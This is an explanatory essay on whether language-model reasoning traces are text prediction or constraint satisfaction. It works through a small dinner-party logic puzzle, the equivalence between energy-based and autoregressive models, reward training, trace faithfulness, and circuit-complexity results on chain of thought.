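# Is Extended Reasoning in Language Models Text Prediction or Constraint Satisfaction, and How Should Its Traces Be Read?

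## What happens when a language model reasons at length, and what are the two accounts of it?

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text before it. Chatbots run on such models. Since 2024, several companies have also built *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. This written working is the *reasoning trace*, which many researchers call a chain of thought. On a hard question, it can run to thousands of words.

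The method works. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Even Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who objects to calling these traces reasoning, speaks of "wondrous times" in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

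People disagree about what the trace is. On the *prediction account*, it is probable text, learned from examples, and it resembles reasoning because the examples did. On the *constraint account*, the written steps hold information that later steps use, and they limit what may follow, much as the rules of a puzzle limit its solution.

### A small puzzle and a trace that solves it

Ann, Ben and Cal may or may not come to dinner. Ann or Ben comes. If Ann comes, Cal comes. If Ben comes, Cal comes. Ann and Cal do not both come. Who comes?

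There are eight possible guest lists. The rule that Ann or Ben comes removes the two lists with neither of them. The lists with Ann also fail, because Ann brings Cal, and Ann and Cal may not both come. That leaves Ben alone or Ben with Cal. Ben brings Cal, so Ben and Cal come and Ann does not.

A short trace for the puzzle could read:

> Suppose Ann comes. Then Cal comes. But Ann and Cal do not both come. So Ann does not come. Ann or Ben comes, so Ben comes. If Ben comes, Cal comes, so Cal comes. Wait, check the last rule. Ann is absent, so it holds. Answer: Ben and Cal.

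Real traces ramble more than this. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied the traces of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found a fairly regular structure. The model restates the problem, breaks it down and reaches an interim answer, reconsiders that answer (often many times), and then settles on a final one. One example is a school arithmetic problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The model reaches 3 bolts within a few lines, then goes back over the phrase "half that much" three more times before giving 3 as its answer. On a harder question, about seating eight people at a round table, it reaches the correct figure of 720 early on but later arrives at 240 and then 480.

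### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. "Ann" is probably one token, while a rare surname might take four. The model is a network with many layers of arithmetic, and training sets the fixed numbers, called parameters, that the arithmetic uses. One run through the layers, called a *forward pass*, takes in all the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) write this as a function from token sequences to probability distributions. The next token v_t has probability p(v_t | v_1, …, v_{t−1}), which depends on all the tokens before it.

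After the words "So Ann does not", for instance, the token "come" might get a probability of 0.95 and "attend" 0.01, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. The software then *samples*: it draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. Then the network runs again on the longer text. If M stands for one pass plus one draw, the whole procedure is

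new text = old text + M(old text),

which repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The final answer comes out of the same loop as the trace. As the programmer Armin Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), special marker tokens separate the two, and the software uses the markers to send the trace to a different place from the answer. (Several companies then keep the raw trace back and show users a summary.)

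A language model uses a single forward pass for each token, however hard the choice, as Noci, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Thinking into the Future*. Sampling a token then commits the model to one option. If a problem needs more work than one pass can do, the model must spread the work over several passes and have some way to carry results from one to the next.

That something is the text. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the growing sequence of tokens is the only thing that persists. Real systems do cache earlier internal results to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the tokens. Once the line "So Ann does not come" exists, every later pass takes it as input, along with the rules of the puzzle.

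Levy and colleagues compare a language model reasoning at length to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and before each reset they may add one word to the board. Anyone in that position would start writing down intermediate results. They might well use a private shorthand, and much of what they worked out in each ten seconds would never reach the board.

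### From a prompt to a training method

Extended reasoning began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples, with the steps written out, before a question. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model output 27 when the example before the question gave only an answer. When the example included steps, the model output 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then the correct answer, 9. With eight such examples, the largest models more than doubled their accuracy on a standard set of school word problems, while models well below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing. Wei and colleagues called the text a "chain of thought" because it "mimics" a step-by-step thought process, but they left open what the network computes.

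Two years later, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained, rather than just prompted, to reason at length. The training method was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces attempts, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics exam for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o.

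OpenAI gave few details of the training. DeepSeek published its own recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and the way that recipe hands out reward matters to both accounts. The approach now goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines as training on tasks whose outcomes a program can check, with no need for human ratings. For each question DeepSeek's system sampled 16 outputs from an experimental model, R1-Zero. A rule-based check gave a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the working between the right markers. Each output then got a score relative to its group:

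score = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose all 16 outputs have the right format and 4 of them have the right answer. The 4 correct outputs score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes each correct output more probable as a whole and each incorrect one less probable. A trace that reaches "Ben and Cal" through a false step gets the same +1.7 as one with no errors.

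During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and the word "wait" became much more common in them. DeepSeek's researchers describe this as reflection that nobody had taught the model. The released model, R1, is weaker evidence for that, because DeepSeek first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding reasoning. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered accuracy but made the results easier for people to read. Marjanović and colleagues warn that R1's humanlike habits may come largely from the choice of training data. That objection doesn't apply to R1-Zero, though its base model had already learned from a very large body of text before it was trained with any reward.

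### The two accounts

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint*, give a blunt version of the prediction account, calling the process "constrained imitation". In their account, asking a model to think step by step makes it more likely to produce text that resembles the worked solutions in its training data. Each step becomes part of the context for the next, and because such steps usually preceded correct answers in the data, they make a correct answer more likely too. The network doesn't need to work with abstract symbols to do this. Shao and Cheng therefore predict that a model that adds three-digit numbers correctly by copying the familiar carrying steps should fail in a radically different notation whose rules it would have to derive.

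Kambhampati has a related hypothesis, "approximate retrieval". In Quanta Magazine, he compared the trace to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter as long as they help bring up something useful. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that traces improve answers but object to reading them as an account of how the model reached its answer. They argue that a model trained on huge amounts of human writing will produce human-sounding "hmm" and "aha", and that the resemblance may be accidental.

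On the prediction account, the model writes "So Ann does not come" in the dinner puzzle because that line is probable in passages of this kind. Its training data contain many small logic puzzles with solutions, and many of those solutions start with "Suppose", reach a contradiction and reject the supposition. On this view, the answer is right because the puzzle is ordinary. If the puzzle were larger or stranger, the same fluent phrases could easily lead to a wrong guest list.

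People sometimes call the constraint account "symbolic containment", a phrase with no standard technical definition. Here it means that the written steps contain symbolic state (facts such as "Ann: no") that limits which continuations and answers are admissible. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) hypothesizes a version of this, in which the tokens store intermediate values, as variables do in a program, and changing a stored value changes the final output. Levy and colleagues' description of the text as the only carrier of state also fits this account.

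On this account, "So Ann does not come" is a stored result. The later line "Ann or Ben comes, so Ben comes" depends on it, because the rule about Ann and Ben implies nothing about Ben until Ann's case is settled. If someone changes the stored line to "So Ann comes" and lets the model continue, the account predicts that the model will either reach a contradiction, since Ann brings Cal and the two may not both come, or go back and reject the altered line. If the model still writes "so Ben comes" without responding to the change, it was not using the line as a stored result.

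The two camps use the word "constraint" differently. The tight constraint in Shao and Cheng's title is a *constraint on form*, which requires the output to look like numbered steps or a worked solution. The constraint account concerns *constraints on content*, which are limits set by what an earlier step states. A model could satisfy every constraint on form while ignoring every constraint on content, and its answer would then be well formatted but wrong.

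A written step cannot rule anything out by itself. A program for solving puzzles deletes the options that its rules exclude, whereas a language model always gives some probability to every token. As Grünefeld and colleagues note, language models do not in general enforce logical validity. "Admissible" therefore means admissible by the rules of the problem, and experiments are needed to determine whether the network's probabilities respect those rules.

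### Training, computation and meaning

Each account combines claims about how the model was trained, what it computes, and what its words mean. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and much of the argument between the two camps comes from shifting from one to another.

The two accounts mostly agree on how the models are trained but disagree about what follows from it. Training a network to predict text leaves open how it does so, since a network could predict the last line of a solved puzzle by solving the puzzle. Defenders of the prediction account therefore can't infer from this training that the network only imitates. Rewarding correct answers need not favour sound steps either, as the scoring rule above shows, though defenders of the constraint account sometimes assume that it must. Kambhampati and colleagues stress that this kind of training doesn't guarantee a correct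 trace. The format of the output doesn't settle the question either, because Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove a one-to-one correspondence between models that choose token by token and models that score whole texts at once.

The claim about computation is about what happens inside the network between one line and the next. The network could produce the same words, "so Ben comes", by retrieving Ann's status and applying the rule about Ann and Ben, by matching the whole passage to similar passages and continuing accordingly, or by doing some of each.

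Another question is whether the network uses a written step according to the meaning a reader would give it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model was "reasoning like a human would". The constraint account doesn't require anything so strong, and Levy and colleagues, who defend a version of it, reject the literal reading of traces altogether. Their example is the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42), a sequence in which each number follows from all the earlier ones. A program that computes 42 this way needs the earlier numbers, but it could write each one with ten added, as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and subtract the ten whenever it reads one back. The stored values would constrain the result exactly as before, but a reader who took them at face value would be wrong about every one.

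It is unclear whether real models do anything like this. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on so much ordinary language may incline a network to use words in roughly their ordinary senses. Still, the example shows that someone can accept the constraint account of computation and doubt that the words in a trace have their ordinary meanings.

### Valid and faithful

A trace is *valid* if its steps follow from one another. It is *faithful* if it matches the computation that produced the answer. The dinner trace is valid, and anyone can confirm that with the four rules and a pencil. But here is another valid trace for the same puzzle:

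> Ann or Ben comes, and either one brings Cal. So Cal comes. Ann and Cal do not both come, so Ann does not come. So Ben comes.

This trace settles Cal first, whereas the earlier one settled Ann first. If the network worked out Cal's case first and then wrote the earlier trace, that trace is valid but unfaithful. The same is true if the network recognised "Ben and Cal" as the likely answer in a single pass and wrote the derivation without using it to reach the answer. A trace can also be invalid but faithful. For example, a network might wrongly assume that "if Ben comes, Cal comes" also holds in reverse, and write "Cal comes, so Ben comes". That step is invalid even though its conclusion happens to be true, and it faithfully records what the network did.

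In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw a related distinction between faithful explanations and *plausible* ones, which people find convincing. They advise against using human judgement to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

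In an early check, Wei and colleagues read 50 traces in which the model LaMDA had reached the right answer, and found that all but two were logically and mathematically correct. That is good evidence of validity, at least on school word problems, but almost no evidence of faithfulness. Reading traces can't establish faithfulness. That requires changing a line of the trace, or a value inside the network, and checking whether the answer changes.

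## Are prediction and constraint satisfaction rival descriptions?

Changing a line of a trace can distinguish the two accounts only if they imply different results. They may not always do so, because Blondel and colleagues proved a correspondence between token-by-token models and whole-text models. The proof is short, and readers can check the correspondence by hand on the dinner puzzle.

### Scoring whole texts and scoring tokens

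An *energy-based model* starts from a function R(x, Y), which gives a score to a prompt x together with a complete response Y. Higher is better here. (The name comes from physics, where −R would be the energy.) To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the score and divides by the total:

p(Y | x) = exp R(x, Y) / Σ exp R(x, Y′),

where the sum runs over every possible response Y′. Rules fit easily into a model of this kind, because R can simply drop by some amount for each rule that a response breaks. It makes no difference whether two clashing statements are in adjacent lines or ten pages apart.

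An *autoregressive model*, which is what an ordinary language model is, starts from a function q(s, y) that scores one next token y given the text so far, s. The probability of that token is

π(y | s) = exp q(s, y) / Σ exp q(s, y′),

where the sum runs only over the vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

The practical difference is the number of terms in each sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the sum for one token has 100,000 terms, which is easy to compute. The sum over all responses of a thousand tokens has 10^5000 terms, which is too many to ever compute. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares this to a single debt that is due in instalments in the autoregressive model and all at once in the energy-based model.

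### The mapping

Suppose the whole-text score R is a sum of contributions r(s, y), one for each token as the model writes it. This loses nothing, since R can always give zero to every token but the last and put the entire score there. Now define q by working backwards from the end of the text:

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s⊕y), where V(s) = log Σ exp q(s, y′).

Here s⊕y means the text s with the token y added. Nothing can follow the token that ends a response, so q for that token is just r. One token earlier, V combines the scores of all the possible last tokens, and the same step repeats back to the prompt. V(s) therefore sums over every possible continuation of s. A token's q is its own contribution plus a measure of how good its possible continuations are.

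To see that both models give the same probabilities, write the probability of one token as

π(y | s) = exp(r(s, y) + V(s⊕y) − V(s)).

In the product over a whole response, every V except V(x) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave exp(R(x, Y) − V(x)). This is the energy-based formula, because exp V(x) is the sum of exp R(x, Y) over all responses. The reverse conversion is r(s, y) = q(s, y) − V(s⊕y), so each q corresponds to exactly one r and vice versa.

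Reinforcement learning researchers call the equation for q the soft Bellman equation and V the soft value function. Blondel and colleagues derive both from the chain rule of probability, so the result holds for any distribution over texts of limited length.

### The dinner puzzle with numbers

Suppose a response has three tokens, which determine, in order, whether Ann, Ben and Cal are on the guest list. Each list starts with a weight of 1, and each rule it breaks divides that weight by 10 (so R falls by ln 10, about 2.3).

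| Ann | Ben | Cal | Broken rules | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| comes | comes | comes | not both Ann and Cal | 0.1 |
| comes | comes | away | Ann brings Cal; Ben brings Cal | 0.01 |
| comes | away | comes | not both Ann and Cal | 0.1 |
| comes | away | away | Ann brings Cal | 0.1 |
| away | comes | comes | none | 1 |
| away | comes | away | Ben brings Cal | 0.1 |
| away | away | comes | Ann or Ben | 0.1 |
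| away | away | away | Ann or Ben | 0.1 |

The weights total 0.31 if Ann comes and 1.3 if she stays away. V is the logarithm of each total, so it is −1.17 after "Ann comes" and 0.26 after "Ann stays away". The first token is "Ann stays away" with probability 1.3/1.61, or 0.81. After that, "Ben comes" has probability 1.1/1.3, or 0.85, and then "Cal comes" has probability 1/1.1, or 0.91. The product of the three is 1/1.61, or 0.62, which is the solution's share of the total weight.

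Neither option for Ann breaks a rule by itself, so r is zero for both at the first token, and a model that used only r would give them equal probability. The preference for "Ann stays away" comes entirely from V, which reflects what would happen to Ben and Cal, so a next-token probability can include this kind of lookahead.

The rules in this example are soft, and a larger penalty makes them stricter. If each broken rule divided the weight by 1,000 instead, the solution's share would rise from 0.62 to 0.994.

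Generating the tokens in a different order can give a complete guest list the same probability. If the response settles Ben first, then Ann, then Cal, the three probabilities become 0.75, 0.91 and 0.91, and their product is still 0.62. So a reader can't tell from a model's probabilities for complete guest lists in what order it worked them out.

### Where reward comes in

The mapping also has something to say about reinforcement learning. Developers commonly train a model to maximise

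average reward − KL(p, p_ref),

where p_ref is the model before this training and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/p_ref) over the responses that the new model p writes. It is zero only if p and p_ref agree, so the penalty keeps the new model close to the old one. Define

p*(Y | x) = p_ref(Y | x) exp R(x, Y) / Z,

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a line of algebra, the objective becomes log Z − KL(p, p*). Nothing in log Z depends on p, so the best possible p is p* itself. And p* is an energy-based model with the score R + log p_ref.

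Suppose the old model solved the puzzle 20% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of ln 10. Correct responses then have a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and incorrect ones have a weight of 0.8, so the new success rate is 2/2.8, or 71%.

The two terms of that score closely resemble the two accounts. R can check an answer against the rules of the problem, while log p_ref measures how probable the text was under a model trained on other text. At the optimum the two terms add up, so it makes little sense to ask which one the trained model "really" follows.

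The formula has a less comfortable consequence too. If two traces earn the same reward, training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Say that a sound derivation of "Ben and Cal" was three times as probable as one that gets there through a false step. At the optimum it is still three times as probable. Sound traces become more common overall, because unsound ones more often end in a wrong answer and lose out, but among the traces with the right answer the mix stays as it was. (This holds for the exact optimum on a single prompt. A real network shares its parameters across millions of prompts, and may do better or worse.)

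The same formula helps with a popular dispute over whether chatbots are just next-token predictors. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper asked GPT-2, an old model trained only to predict text, who was president in 1880. It continued with an invented sentence about a president who resigned. Piper argues that current chatbots are not simply next-token predictors, because later training made them answer questions. A reader replied under the article that such training only shifts the distribution of predictions. The reader is right about the form of the model, which still gives a probability to each possible next token. But after training with reward, those probabilities no longer estimate how often a token follows in any body of text, so they are "predictions" only in format.

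### What the equivalence leaves open

In a plain-language summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Blondel and colleagues say that a model that has learned to predict the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response in advance. This claim depends on the prediction being perfect. The proof treats q as a table with an entry for every possible text. It doesn't show that a given network, which has to compute each entry from the text so far, can get V right. Blondel and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that q has to cover both the immediate score and a possibly complex sum over futures, using an architecture that only looks back.

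They also prove a bound for imperfect networks. If a network's q is off by at most ε everywhere, the KL divergence between its distribution and the energy-based one is at most 2Tε, where T is the maximum length. When ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.06 for a three-token guest list, which is very small, but 20 for a thousand-token trace, which guarantees almost nothing. The true gap may be much smaller. In their experiments, which used tiny synthetic models with few enough possible texts to compute every sum exactly, both kinds of model reached the same minimum at nearly the same speed. They leave the effect of thinking traces to future work.

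For some rules, V is out of reach in principle. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, use strings made of a logic puzzle followed by one of its solutions. Such strings are quick to check but can be hard to predict, as the dinner party shows. Suppose we add a guest called Zoe to the front of the list and apply the original rules only if she comes. A perfect predictor must give "Zoe comes" a probability above zero exactly when the original puzzle has a solution. Getting this one probability right therefore means determining whether the puzzle is solvable, and for large puzzles that problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. On a standard assumption (slightly stronger than P ≠ NP), no autoregressive model of reasonable size and speed can get all such probabilities even approximately right, however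 long it is trained. This is a worst-case result, so we can infer little from it about typical puzzles, and a model that writes steps before its answer has more passes to work with.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, argued that next-token training can itself fail to teach a model to plan. Blondel and colleagues answer that a model that minimised the training objective would look ahead, so the failure must come from not reaching the minimum. This seems right as a defence of the objective, but it does little to show whether a particular network, which has certainly not reached the minimum, has learned to plan.

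A cruder argument against token-by-token models comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each token has probability ε of being wrong, a response of T tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − ε)^T, which is under 1% when ε is 0.001 and T is 5,000. Miranda points out that the algebra is correct but the assumptions are doubtful, since errors may not be independent and a model may be able to recover from them. A model attempts such a recovery when it rejects an earlier line in its trace.

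A deeper reason the equivalence can't settle the debate between the accounts is that it applies to every predictor, including bad ones. Suppose a model ignores the rules and gives each guest a 0.9 chance of coming. If q is the logarithm of these probabilities, then V is zero everywhere and r equals q. The result is a valid energy-based model whose score rises with the number of guests. It gives the solution a probability of 0.08, and its most probable guest list, all three, breaks a rule.

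A language model can be rewritten as a scorer of whole texts, and a constraint solver as a next-token predictor, so neither rewriting is evidence for the constraint account or the prediction account. The more important question is whether the scores track the rules of the problem. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, explains why they might not. In a model built from a single energy function, every next-token probability comes from that function. An autoregressive network instead learns to approximate each sum over continuations separately, and in general the original function can't be recovered from it. The dinner puzzle has four short rules, but a network's score for Ben after "Ann comes" and its score for Ben after "Ann stays away" need not come from the same four. The inverse mapping will always return some r, but that r may be a huge table that contains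 no rule.

### The argument from levels

Another way to resolve the conflict is to say the two accounts describe different levels. The blogger Scott Alexander does this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction. One level down, according to a prominent neuroscience theory called predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input. But a person doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction or sensory input, and simply follows steps such as carrying the one. Alexander argues that next-token prediction similarly shaped language models, but that this doesn't mean their internal processes look like guessing tokens.

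Alexander's best example is a nearly pure case of next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the current line along helix-like curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. This is a geometric computation rather than a table of which token tends to follow which.

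*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake that Alexander is attacking, which is to conclude that a system lacks some capacity because a less flattering description of its workings is also true. For example, a piano is a set of hammers hitting strings, but it still produces harmony. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) defends a similar position, while granting that engineers build and train the models to predict the next token.

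The negative half of this argument works, but next-token training is equally compatible with a mechanism that matches passages to similar passages. The analogy with evolution can't support Alexander's further claim that the structures inside look like "good, normal thinking". The line-break example can't support it either, since counting characters is very different from applying the rule about Ann and Cal. *A Philosophical Introduction* is more careful here and leaves the question to experiments on the inner workings of trained models.

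What a model learned to predict can also affect how well it follows a rule. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 on tasks such as decoding simple ciphers and reversing lists of words. The rule for reversing a list is the same whatever the words are, but o1 did substantially better when the correct output was probable text than when it was improbable, and it used more tokens on the improbable cases. We would expect this if something like the log p_ref term stays in the score after training with reward, though the match is only qualitative because OpenAI hasn't published o1's objective. o1 is an old model by now, and the effect may well be weaker in its successors.

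### Højer's objection

Højer (2025) argues in the opposite direction in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*. The definitions of reasoning that Højer collects from the literature mostly describe thinking logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. A language model, by contrast, is a *Markov kernel*, a function that takes a context of limited length and returns probabilities for the next token. Training fits this function to the statistics of a body of text and does not enforce logic. The output can look logical because the function has picked up regularities in the data. Højer prefers to call the process "inference", in the statistical sense.

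This argument fails if it rests only on the form of the model. A short program could read the dinner puzzle, test all eight guest lists and print the one that breaks no rule, one token at a time. With a limit on the length of its input, this program is also a Markov kernel, and it gives probability 1 to the right token every time. So being a kernel can't be what stops a language model from applying the rules. Højer comes close to the Redescription Fallacy here, although the paper presents the Markov view as an illustration and also relies on experiments in which models fail simple logical tasks.

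Højer's stronger point is that nothing guarantees consistency, but people have no such guarantee either. Højer takes the idea that a rational agent's choices should not depend on irrelevant changes in wording from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who showed that human choices do. A definition that excludes every system that is sometimes inconsistent would also exclude people.

Højer's most useful proposal is a pair of quantities that measure what is in dispute. The first, ε, is how far the next-token probabilities move when someone rewrites the prompt without changing its logic, for instance by renaming Ann or reordering the rules. The second, δ, is how far the probability of a conclusion falls short of 1 when the premises imply it. In the worked example above, ε is zero because the weights don't depend on anyone's name. After "Ann stays away, Ben comes", the rules imply that Cal comes,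 and the model gives this a probability of 0.91, so δ is 0.09. With the harsher penalty of 1,000, δ drops to 0.001. A model that merely imitated familiar puzzles could have a small δ for Ann, Ben and Cal but a large ε if the guests were given unusual names.

Højer regards such numbers only as measures of the kernel's stability. A defender of the constraint account can accept this and still care a great deal how small the numbers are. The remaining disagreement is about the word "reasoning", and no experiment will settle it, because the usual definitions include "thinking" and the two sides don't agree on what thinking requires.

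### Where the accounts do differ

With the wording out of the way, there are four kinds of test on which the accounts expect different results.

| Test | Prediction account | Constraint account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New problems, with familiar rules in unfamiliar words or notation | Accuracy falls as the text moves away from the training examples | Accuracy depends on how much work the rules require, and hardly at all on the wording |
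| Changed steps, where someone alters a line and lets the model continue | The answer often survives, because the passage still resembles ones that end that way | Later lines change as the altered line implies, or the model rejects the line |
| Internal mechanism | The network matches phrasing and layout to similar passages | The network reads a value such as "Ann: no" from the text and applies a rule to it |
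| Omitted causes, where something that the trace never mentions moves the answer | Common, since a likely-looking derivation can accompany almost any answer | Rare when the answer takes many passes, because intermediate results have to go through the text |

A model that reasons by applying rules can still fail on very large puzzles. If it applies each rule correctly 99% of the time, it will complete a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time, so failure on large puzzles alone doesn't show that a model is imitating. Comparing its results on puzzles of the same size but different wording is more informative. Success on a new problem is also hard to interpret, because nobody can check the whole training set for something similar.

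A pure text predictor also reacts to altered lines, so a reaction alone doesn't separate the two accounts. After "So Ann comes", it would probably write "So Cal comes" because the wording is familiar. An experimenter could distinguish them by running the puzzle once with the rule "if Ann comes, Cal comes" and once with "if Ann comes, Cal stays away", and altering Ann's line in both. Only a model that uses Ann's stored value together with the rule will change its answer about Cal in opposite directions.

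To test whether the network uses a pattern of activity that corresponds to "Ann: no", the experimenter has to change the pattern and see whether "Ben comes" changes too. Finding the pattern isn't enough, because it could be a by-product that nothing later uses.

A derivation may omit a cause of the answer. Suppose the prompt mentions in passing that the host expects Ann and Cal, and the model gives that answer with a tidy derivation that never mentions the host. On a puzzle this small, the hint could influence the answer within a single forward pass, which is consistent with the constraint account. Evidence against the account would be unmentioned hints regularly determining the answers to problems too long for one pass, even though every written step pointed to a different answer.

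## What can written steps compute that a single pass cannot?

A problem is too long for one pass when its answer depends on a longer chain of intermediate results than the network's layers can work through. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks in which each layer processes every token at the same time. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small calculation at each token combines that information. A layer can therefore do many calculations in parallel, but it can only use results from the layers below it, and engineers fix the number of layers when they design the network.

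Suppose the host of a much larger dinner has a hundred rules of the form "if Ann comes, Ben comes", in scrambled order, and wants to know whether Zoe comes if Ann does. If each guest brings at most one other, a network that follows one rule per layer may need a hundred layers. A shortcut is to double the number of links covered with each layer. The first layer can find, for every guest at once, who is two links further on. The next can combine these results to reach four links on, and seven layers can cover 128 links. But any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list, unless a better shortcut exists.

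Written steps remove this limit. One pass writes "so Ben comes", and the next pass starts again at the bottom layer with that line in its input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. After a hundred such lines, the network has followed a hundred links without any single pass having to follow more than one.

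Some tasks that look serial can be done in parallel. A person finding the remainder when the sum of a long list of numbers is divided by 7 would keep a running total, but a shallow network can in principle add all the numbers at once. Complexity theory helps distinguish such tasks from those with no known shortcut.

### Circuits, layers and traces

Theorists model parallel computation with *circuits*, networks of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) that turn a string of bits into an answer. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates. AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when each gate may take any number of inputs. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input length n, for instance as n² or n³. TC0 also allows gates that output the majority of their inputs. In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow in proportion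 to log n. AC0 lies inside TC0, which lies inside NC1.

A transformer with a fixed number of layers is much like a circuit of constant depth. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) starts from an earlier proof that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. The transformers it studies store numbers with a precision proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. Li and colleagues prove a tighter limit, AC0, for transformers that use a constant number of digits and round after every addition, which is closer to what real hardware does. Both papers then work out how much written steps add to what a transformer can compute.

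| Written steps for an input of length n | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Only problems in AC0 |
| About log n | Only problems in L | Still only problems in AC0 |
| About n | All regular languages | Every circuit with about n gates |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

L is the class of problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n, and P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. P/poly is like P but allows a different circuit for each input length. A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading the input once.

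Merrill and Sabharwal's general result compares a transformer with a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. With t written steps, a suitable transformer can carry out at least t steps of a Turing machine. Conversely, a Turing machine can reproduce the transformer's computation on an input of length n in roughly t² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their proof, each token in the trace records one move of the machine, but the tape itself is never written out. To choose the next move, the network computes the machine's current tape position from the recorded moves, then uses attention to find the last symbol written there.

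Li and colleagues' proof uses one written step for each gate of a circuit. Each step is one token, the gate's output (0 or 1). A code attached to each position in the text specifies which gate the network computes next and where its inputs are. These position codes hold the whole circuit and can differ for every input length, so the result is further from real models in this respect than Merrill and Sabharwal's.

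A very short trace adds little. Li and colleagues explain that T yes-or-no tokens allow 2^T possible traces, so if T is log₂ n, there are only n. A shallow circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the network would have written. Merrill and Sabharwal's bound for logarithmic traces is slightly looser, but they know of no concrete reasoning problem where so few steps would help.

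### What the theorems assume

For constant-precision transformers, the gap between a single pass and a long trace is proved without relying on any conjecture. AC0 circuits can't tell whether a long string of bits contains an odd number of 1s, so on a long enough guest list, no such transformer can determine in a single pass whether an odd number of people are coming. A trace can go down the list and write after each guest whether the count so far is odd or even, which takes only one small update per guest.

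For the more precise transformers, the gap depends on the assumption, made in both papers, that TC0 and NC1 are different classes. In 1986, David Barrington proved that, given five cups and a list of ways to rearrange them, deciding whether the cups end up in their original order is as hard as any problem in NC1. If the assumption holds, a single pass can't do this for lists of every length. With a trace, the network can write down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, so it never has to look further back in the trace than the last line. Merrill and Sabharwal make similar assumptions for some harder problems, such as deciding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets.

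The claims about what a transformer *can't* do depend on these assumptions, but the constructions with written steps don't. If TC0 and NC1 turned out to be the same, single passes would be more powerful than expected, but traces could still do everything in the table. The constructions do idealise the network somewhat. In Merrill and Sabharwal's, for example, attention averages over a chosen set of tokens and completely ignores the rest, which real attention only approximates. Both results have held up so far, and *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites them in its survey of the field.

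The theorems are about growth, so we can't use them to predict the length at which a particular model will fail. A network with dozens of layers could well solve the three-guest puzzle, and much larger puzzles, in a single pass.

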